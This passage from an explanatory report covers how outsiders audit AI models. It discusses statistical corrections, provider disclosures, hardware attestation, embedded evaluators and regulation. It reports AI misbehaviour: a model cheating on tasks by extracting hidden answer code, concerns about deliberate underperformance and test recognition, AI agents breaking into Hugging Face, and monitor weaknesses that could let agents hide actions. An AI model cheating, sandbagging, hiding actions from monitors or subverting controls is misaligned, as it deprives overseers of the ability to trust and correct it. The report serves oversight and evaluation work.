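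Liu and Yang set the judging rules before the first run, and a program applied them. When they checked the blinding, they found that the tool's error messages revealed the code that added the flaw, and they corrected this before the test began.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample size was 24, and the 95% interval was 80% to 99%. A program written to look for the three kinds of planted flaw found the flaw in all 24 models.

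The false reports matter more to anyone designing an audit. Of the 1,089 reported problems that could be checked, 60% failed the check set in advance. The researchers had expected at most 10% to fail. Most of the failures described something real but smaller than the threshold, or something true only of some patients. In 15% of the 1,089 reports, the researchers couldn't find the described problem in the model. Even on the eight models without planted flaws, 21 of 24 runs reported at least one problem.

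As with Prasanna and colleagues' auditor, a report of a problem was therefore almost no evidence by itself of a planted flaw, since such reports were only about 1.1 times as likely for a flawed model as for a clean one. An evaluator who had planted flaws in every model would have seen the 96% but not the similar rate for clean models. The details of the reports were more useful, since the planted flaw came first on the list in 68 of the 69 successful runs.

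The consumer group can use the same approach. It takes 60 safe chatbot answers and changes one fact in each, such as a maximum dose, without altering the length or style. It also prepares 300 answers that outside specialists have confirmed as safe. It mixes all 360 with the real ones, and the pharmacists grade everything without knowing the source, account or date. Suppose they miss 3 of the 60 planted errors (5%) and wrongly flag 6 of the 300 safe answers (2%). If *o* is the observed unsafe rate, *m* the share of unsafe answers missed and *f* the share of safe answers flagged, the corrected rate is

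$$p = \frac{o-f}{1-m-f} = \frac{0.10-0.02}{1-0.05-0.02} \approx 8.6\%$$

The 95% interval is about 3.7% to 13.5% after also allowing for uncertainty in the pharmacists' error rates. The group needs more safe answers than planted errors because most real answers are safe, so even a small false-alarm rate has a large effect on the estimate.

Liu and Yang's success rate doesn't carry over to chatbots. Their models take 25 facts about a patient and always return the same number for the same patient. GPT-6 Astra could change one fact at a time, and a program could check its claims with further queries. A chatbot accepts any text, can answer the same question differently each time and may change during the audit, and a pharmacist may have to judge whether its advice is unsafe. The flaws planted in Liu and Yang's models were also large, and GPT-6 Astra's instructions named the three kinds of problem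 to look for. It missed only the smallest of the reversed risk factors. The pharmacists may likewise catch a planted tenfold overdose but miss a subtle interaction between two drugs, so the planted errors should include ones that are hard to spot.

### Writing the report

The auditors record what a reader would need to repeat or challenge the study. The Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART) is a checklist for studies of chatbots that give health advice. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* follows it and reports model identifiers, access routes, query dates, location and the sources of its prompts. Such details are often missing. *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models* cites an earlier review that found large differences in how studies reported model versions, dates and prompting. Kaur reviewed nine public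 documents about leading AI models and found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

| Item | What the group reports |
|---|---|
| Product | Free plan on the public website, British accounts, search on, memory off |
| Model | The name shown on the site on each date, which the group could not verify |
| Questions | 200, picked at random from 3,000 helpline questions |
| Runs | Five per question, across five accounts and five dates, with the time of each |
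| Unsafe answers | 100 of 1,000, from 28 questions |
| Within-question correlation | 0.8 |
| Pharmacists' errors | 3 of 60 unsafe answers missed, 6 of 300 safe answers flagged |
| Estimated rate | 8.6% (95% interval 3.7% to 13.5%) |

It publishes every answer and grade too, except for 50 questions that it keeps for a later test.

The whole interval is above 2%, so under its rule the group should warn members. It then considers which hidden facts could reverse that conclusion. A substituted model couldn't reverse it, because the claim is about the product, not any particular weights. Training on similar questions would probably have made the chatbot look safer than it is, and recognising the test might have done the same. These possibilities would be much more worrying if the group had found no unsafe answers.

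An unusual configuration on the test accounts is a bigger threat to the finding. Suppose some free users had a different system prompt that never led to unsafe advice. About 46% of free users would need to have that prompt to bring even the lower limit of 3.7% down to 2%. If the provider assigned prompts at random, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of the five test accounts received it. But if the provider gave every new account a trial prompt, all five test accounts would have had it, and most users might have had a safer one. The group could check by asking some long-standing members to repeat the questions from their own accounts. The provider could also have changed the system prompt on 1 October. The finding would then still be true of September but perhaps not of the current product.

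The table shows an overstated version and a correctly limited version of the group's conclusion, both for its actual result and for a hypothetical result in which no question received an unsafe answer.

| Result | Overstated | Correctly limited |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unsafe answers in 1,000 | "This AI model gives dangerous medical advice one time in ten." | "On five dates in September 2026, we estimate that about 9% of the answers that free British accounts received on this website to ordinary medication questions were unsafe (95% interval 4% to 13%). Our questions came from a pharmacists' helpline. We don't know which model version or hidden instructions produced the answers, and other accounts or later dates may differ." |
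| No unsafe answers to 200 questions | "This chatbot is safe for questions about medicines." | "We found no unsafe answers to 200 questions. For similar questions, accounts and dates, this is consistent with an unsafe rate of up to about 1.5%. The chatbot may do worse on other questions or if it recognised our test." |

The first overstated sentence attributes to the model something that the system prompt or web search might have caused, extends a result about medicines to all medical advice, and omits the margin of error and the correction for the pharmacists' mistakes. Some published studies word their conclusions more carefully. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* limits its findings to what the public websites returned during a defined period and warns against reading them as permanent rankings of the hidden weights. *A comparative cross-sectional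 evaluation of generative AI chatbots*, which used five days of data, detected no overall difference in safety between its five chatbots but says that it doesn't establish equal safety or safety in real use.

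## What providers can disclose and how it can be checked

The consumer group could warn its members about unsafe medication advice without the provider's help, but it could not tell them which model or instructions had produced the advice. The provider could have disclosed both without handing over its weights or training data, but the group would have needed some reason to believe the disclosure.

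### The least disclosure that would settle each fact

| Hidden fact | Least disclosure that would settle it | How an evaluator could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot and routing | An identifier in every answer that changes whenever the weights, precision or template change, plus a dated change log | Compare the log with drift tests run from outside |
| Filters and decoding settings | A field in every answer that lists the ones applied | Send requests that should trigger them |
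| System prompt | The full text from every company that added to it, with dates, shown in confidence | Run the model with that text and compare the answers with the product's |
| Test questions in the training data | The result of a search for the evaluator's questions | Include questions for which the evaluator already knows the right result |
| Post-training | Answers to specific questions about what training rewarded | Inspect training records and interview staff |

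With a change log, evaluators would know when to retest a model. UK AISI describes an approach in which evaluators retest after significant changes, such as a new tool, a longer context window or further training for a specialist field. Outsiders can do this only if the provider announces the changes. Even a provider's own documents can leave readers unsure which version of a model they describe. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares GPT-5 with the latest versions of older models such as o3, so the figures for those models may differ slightly from the ones OpenAI published when it launched them.

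A provider's change log wouldn't have to explain each change. If Anthropic had announced on 16 April 2026 that it had changed Claude Code's system prompt, users would have known of one likely cause of the falling quality. Outsiders can also check the log for omissions. If an hourly log-probability test detects a change on a day with no entry, the evaluator can ask the provider to explain it.

The confidential review that Lin and colleagues propose would be enough for system prompts, except that a provider could show the auditor a cleaned-up text written for the review. The provider can rule this out by committing to the text in advance with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that almost certainly changes if a single letter does. The provider adds a random string to the prompt before hashing it, so that nobody can use the code to check guesses at the text, and publishes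 the code on the day the prompt goes live. The auditor later receives the prompt and the string, recalculates the code and checks that it matches. A match proves that the provider had this text on that date, but not that its servers used it.

In a contamination search, the provider doesn't want to reveal its training data, and the evaluator doesn't want to reveal unpublished questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the problem of mutual privacy. Hashes can help here too. The evaluator hashes every run of, say, 13 words in the questions, the provider does the same with its training data, and they compare the hashes. The provider can then read only the parts of the questions that already appear in its training data. Finding paraphrases or translations would require showing the provider the questions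 or using the sealed computing environment described earlier.

The evaluator can test the search by adding 20 problems that have been all over the web for years and 20 written that morning. If the search finds all 20 old problems and none of the new ones, the 95% upper bound on the share of copies it misses is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 14\%$$

Searching the training data for old, famous problems tests how well the search works, assuming those problems were in the data. It doesn't test the provider's honesty, because a provider that can recognise the famous problems could report those matches and leave out any others.

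Evaluators need specific information about post-training. The GPT-5 system card describes the training data as public internet material, information from partners, and material from users and human trainers, which doesn't help an evaluator decide whether a particular test is contaminated. Its account of sycophancy is much more useful. OpenAI scored the model's answers to conversations resembling real use and used the scores as a reward in training. The main GPT-5 model then scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). The test messages also resembled real use, so an evaluator who knows how the model was trained should be wary of treating a similar test as independent evidence. A test with a different format, such as the AITA posts, would be more informative.

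Some training records are too sensitive to publish. Apollo Research argues that an independent reviewer can read them and report only the conclusion, for example that training did not reward deception. The public would have to trust the reviewer, since it could not check that conclusion against the records.

### What METR received from OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has tried asking a provider specific questions. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR tested whether the model could pose a risk of catastrophic loss of control. One worry was that it might underperform on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of the model's reasoning text helped show that this was unlikely and also caught many cases of cheating.

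That conclusion depends on facts that METR could not observe. If OpenAI had penalized the model for writing suspicious reasoning during training, for example, the absence of such reasoning would prove little. METR therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist". OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities and monitoring results were not misleading.

The public cannot judge OpenAI's answers as METR did, so it has to trust both the answers and METR's judgement that they were good enough. Lucas Sato of METR said the published report left out further details and specific wording of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August. He said none of the redactions affected the conclusions.

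For GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, METR published a list of what OpenAI had supplied:

- API access to the final version and to a "railfree" version, apparently one with fewer guardrails
- API access to the model's raw reasoning text
- a guide for outside assessors to setting up Codex, OpenAI's programming agent
- updated answers to key claims from a questionnaire that METR had developed for an earlier pilot report on risk.

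METR tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours), while counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. METR considers neither figure a robust measurement. An evaluator who saw only the pass rates would have got the second figure and might not have known that it included cheating.

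METR nevertheless concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It also drew reassurance from several of OpenAI's practices. How much of this METR could verify varies from one statement to the next:

| Statement | What METR could check with the access it had |
|---|---|
| The model cheats | METR saw this in its own tests |
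| OpenAI's other benchmark scores are accurate | METR could rerun any test whose questions it had |
| The tested version is the one customers get | METR could compare the answers of the two endpoints, but not the weights |
| OpenAI did not train against the reasoning text | Openly bad reasoning fits this claim, but only training records could confirm it |
| OpenAI monitors its internal use of the model extensively | The incidents OpenAI shared show that monitoring caught some misconduct, not how much it missed |

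METR argued that the misconduct it knew about was reassuring, because if OpenAI's monitoring caught cheating and concealment, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. This argument is reasonable for a model that misbehaves openly, but it gets weaker as models improve. A later model with a cleaner record might behave better, or it might have learned to avoid the monitoring. METR says that ordinary testing before release cannot determine which is true, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

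OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's report. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that they would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions or tone because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

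### Ways to check a company's statement

If a provider states that its training never punished a model for what the model wrote in its reasoning text, an auditor could start with the training code and the records of which answers earned rewards. These documents are strong evidence if the auditor chooses which ones to open, because a provider that made the choice could leave out a training run that contradicts its statement.

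Interviews can reveal what the documents omit. An engineer may mention an experiment that nobody wrote up, or explain that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). But interviewees can misremember, and they may speak less freely if their employer chooses them or sits in.

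An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months, with access to its systems and staff. They can follow a lead from a document to an engineer to a training log, and can watch what happens after the company makes its statement. Long access also makes the evaluator dependent on the company, since they may need its goodwill to be invited back.

Hardware attestation lets an evaluator check what software a machine is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip. When the software starts, the chip calculates a hash of the program and, if the system is designed to include them, the model's weights. The evaluator sends a new random number, and the chip signs it together with the hash. The evaluator then checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with the expected one. The random number prevents the provider from replaying an old report.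 The evaluator's connection must also end inside the attested machine's protected environment, because otherwise the provider could attest one machine and answer from another.

Attestation would be most useful combined with an audit. Suppose METR tests a set of weights under contract and publishes their hash. If the public endpoint later attests to the same hash, customers know that they are using the weights METR tested, although neither they nor METR have had a copy. This would solve the problem of model substitution, which statistical tests struggle to detect. But a hash contains no information about how the weights were trained. A model that had learned a hidden behaviour would still produce a valid attestation report, as would one trained on every test question. The report covers the system prompt only if the measured software includes it.

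The provider also physically controls the machines, which makes attestation less secure than the cryptography behind it. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access and about $1,000 of equipment could extract signing keys from current Intel and AMD processors. A provider with those keys could forge attestation reports.

None of these checks is enough alone, so an audit report should state how much confidence its checks justify. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for this. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and see some non-public information. At the second, they examine the whole company, see more non-public information and rely less on the company's own statements. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for developers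 of the most advanced models and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the fourth, verification would be continuous and have to withstand deliberate deception, which would require techniques that aren't yet usable.

On this scale, METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol was close to the first level, since it was short and relied on many answers from OpenAI. An academic with a paid account doesn't reach the first level, however good their statistics, because they have access only to public information.

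### The argument over embedded evaluators

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this with "employee-like access".

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives three reasons to embed outside evaluators in AI companies. First, outside evaluators have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release, but some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally before anyone outside can test them. Apollo argues that pre-release testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Second, many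 of the worst risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use, and testing the model doesn't examine those. Third, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

The argument is persuasive for risks inside AI companies, but it doesn't apply to every audit. The consumer group could measure from outside how often the chatbot gave unsafe advice about medicines, though an embedded evaluator could have explained why it did.

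On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included Stephen Casper, whose paper argued that black-box access is insufficient, and Brundage. The letter sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies should not own them, have other significant business with them or make payment depend on their findings.
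2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to talk directly to the company's board. Redactions should be temporary and limited to matters such as trade secrets, privacy and security.
4. Companies should not retaliate against unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding should survive them.
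5. Evaluators should have the access of senior employees who do similar risk assessments, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Even if a company met all five, its evaluators might learn little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title, and the investigation of the Hugging Face attack illustrates it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which is at most 18 person-days on site. They had more material than they had time to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

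Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) addresses this by starting from the developer's safety claims and setting out what evidence would confirm or refute each one. Apollo later agreed to examine claims at OpenAI, including one that models have not attempted "subversion" (covertly undermining the controls on themselves or their successors) during internal use. By the earlier zero-failure calculation, an evaluator who read 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and found no attempts could still have missed attempts in up to about 1,000 of every million sessions. The evaluator would also need to search for the most suspicious sessions and know whether the records were complete.

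Reuters reports that AI developers fear evaluators could take secrets to rivals, and that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessment can complement but not replace a company's own safety work. The AI Evaluator Forum describes embedded evaluation as a complement to public transparency and to wider access for independent researchers.

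Auditors' financial independence is harder to secure. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access to their models and free use of them, and could withdraw both. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behaviour, accepts no payment for its work at OpenAI, although OpenAI pays the computing costs. Apollo Research excludes staff from evaluating any organisation in which they have a financial interest. This rule addresses personal conflicts of interest, but an organisation can still depend on one company for access to the models it studies.

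Anthropic also chose the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. It acknowledges that there are no standards for evaluators' access and no settled system for funding them. Accenture makes money by helping other businesses use AI, so it has more reason than a nonprofit to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

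### What had been agreed by December 2026

The first trial of embedded evaluation at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August, before Altman's promise. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The two researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. An evaluator outside the company could not have found these weaknesses through the API.

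OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses in its live safeguards, but they had not verified this. The public therefore still had only the company's statement on the most important question, whether the weaknesses had been fixed.

By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced further agreements:

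| Evaluator | People and period | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, announced on 15 October | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic cannot veto findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of one chapter of the August risk report | A narrow investigation of chemical and biological risks | Anthropic must approve it |
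| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Agreed models, data and training runs, and staff approved by OpenAI | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with raw reasoning text, and selected internal tests | Results for released models only. OpenAI can request redactions |

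Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports the Anthropic terms, which are part of a three-tier system. Evaluators on the first tier, SecureBio's, need approval to publish. Those on the second can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only the third tier, METR's, has employee-like access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

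OpenAI's terms are narrower. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the models that worry Apollo most. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027, though the two sides have not agreed on the details.

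Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Apollo's six people will have about 500 working days in total, far more than the team that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons but agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo could therefore report that it asked about a subject and could not publish the answer, which would at least show readers where to be careful.

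OpenAI's other two agreements are harder to judge. Under one, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results. METR and OpenAI have only provisionally agreed on a second assessment. Under the other, Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares Goodfire's arrangement to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

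OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the company's protocols for project scope, on-site work, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. That is a lower standard than Altman had set.

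Von Arx pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher dismissed by OpenAI, had been its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He called the promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that a company under investigation should not approve the investigators or choose whom they may interview. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

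Mowshowitz seems right that the agreements are valuable and voluntary, and that they don't fulfil Altman's promise. METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to meeting the AI Evaluator Forum's fifth condition, on access. Transluce and Apollo come closer to meeting the third condition, on transparency, than the fifth. The company still chooses its evaluators in every case.

### What the law compels

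Providers can withdraw from voluntary agreements, but not from legal duties such as those in the European Union's AI Act. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, following a template from the Commission's AI Office. According to a recital in the Act, the summary should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, for example by listing the main collections of data. For text collected from the web, the template calls for large providers to list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

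A provider's summary of its training data may show that it collected text from a site that hosts a test. The summary won't show whether the provider later removed the test or trained on a paraphrase from somewhere else, so it can give reason to suspect contamination but can rarely confirm it or rule it out.

The Commission can find out much more. Providers must keep technical documentation, including their training methods and the origin and selection of their data, and give it to the AI Office on request. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when this information isn't enough. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever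 is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

With those powers, the Commission could obtain a system prompt, question a provider about post-training and then test the model to check whether the provider's answers are plausible. The Act does not give academics or consumer groups these powers. It also protects trade secrets, so the public may learn only the Commission's conclusion.

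California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems released since 2022 to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must cover 12 subjects, including the datasets' sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, whether the datasets include copyrighted or personal material, when the developer collected the data and whether it used synthetic data. Developers must update the summary before releasing a substantially modified version of the system. Systems used only for security, for operating aircraft or for national defence are exempt.

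The data collection dates are the most useful details for an auditor, because a test written after collection ended cannot have been in the data. But the law lets developers state that collection is continuing, which removes that assurance. The law defines training to include testing and fine-tuning, so the summary should also cover post-training data, though only in general terms. The law creates no inspector to check the summary and sets no penalty of its own.

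Neither law requires a provider to publish its system prompts, keep a public log of changes behind a model name or search its training data for an evaluator's questions. Three of the five disclosures in the table at the start of this section therefore depend on the provider's consent, unless a regulator demands them.

### Terms of service and safe harbours

Evaluators without an agreement also need permission to test. OpenAI's terms of use for individuals prohibit extracting output automatically, trying to discover the underlying components of its services, bypassing safety measures, and using output to develop competing models. Read literally, these rules could cover many of the methods in earlier sections. Automating a chat website extracts output, recovering a hidden system prompt reveals a component, and searching for dangerous answers may mean bypassing a safeguard. Training a student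 model on a provider's answers could count as developing a competing model.

A provider may never enforce such terms against a careful researcher, but it can close an account without going to court. Losing an account halfway through could ruin the design of an audit that rotates questions through several. The risk may also discourage researchers from publishing unwelcome results, because they need the same accounts for their next study.

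*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two commitments for companies. In a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue researchers who test its systems in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. In a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend their accounts for such work. A company that made only one of these commitments could still sue researchers or close their accounts. To stop criminals from posing as researchers, an independent body such as a university could approve applicants in advance, or the company could review suspensions through a fair appeals process.

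Changing copyright law would not achieve the same result. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt research on generative AI from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It found that researchers' difficulties came mainly from AI companies' control over their own platforms.

In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits, but only for evaluators a company has embedded. Academics and consumer groups need it more, since they have no contract to rely on. A safe harbour would let them open accounts, repeat questions and publish the answers without first asking the company they are testing, though it would not give them access to system prompts or training records.
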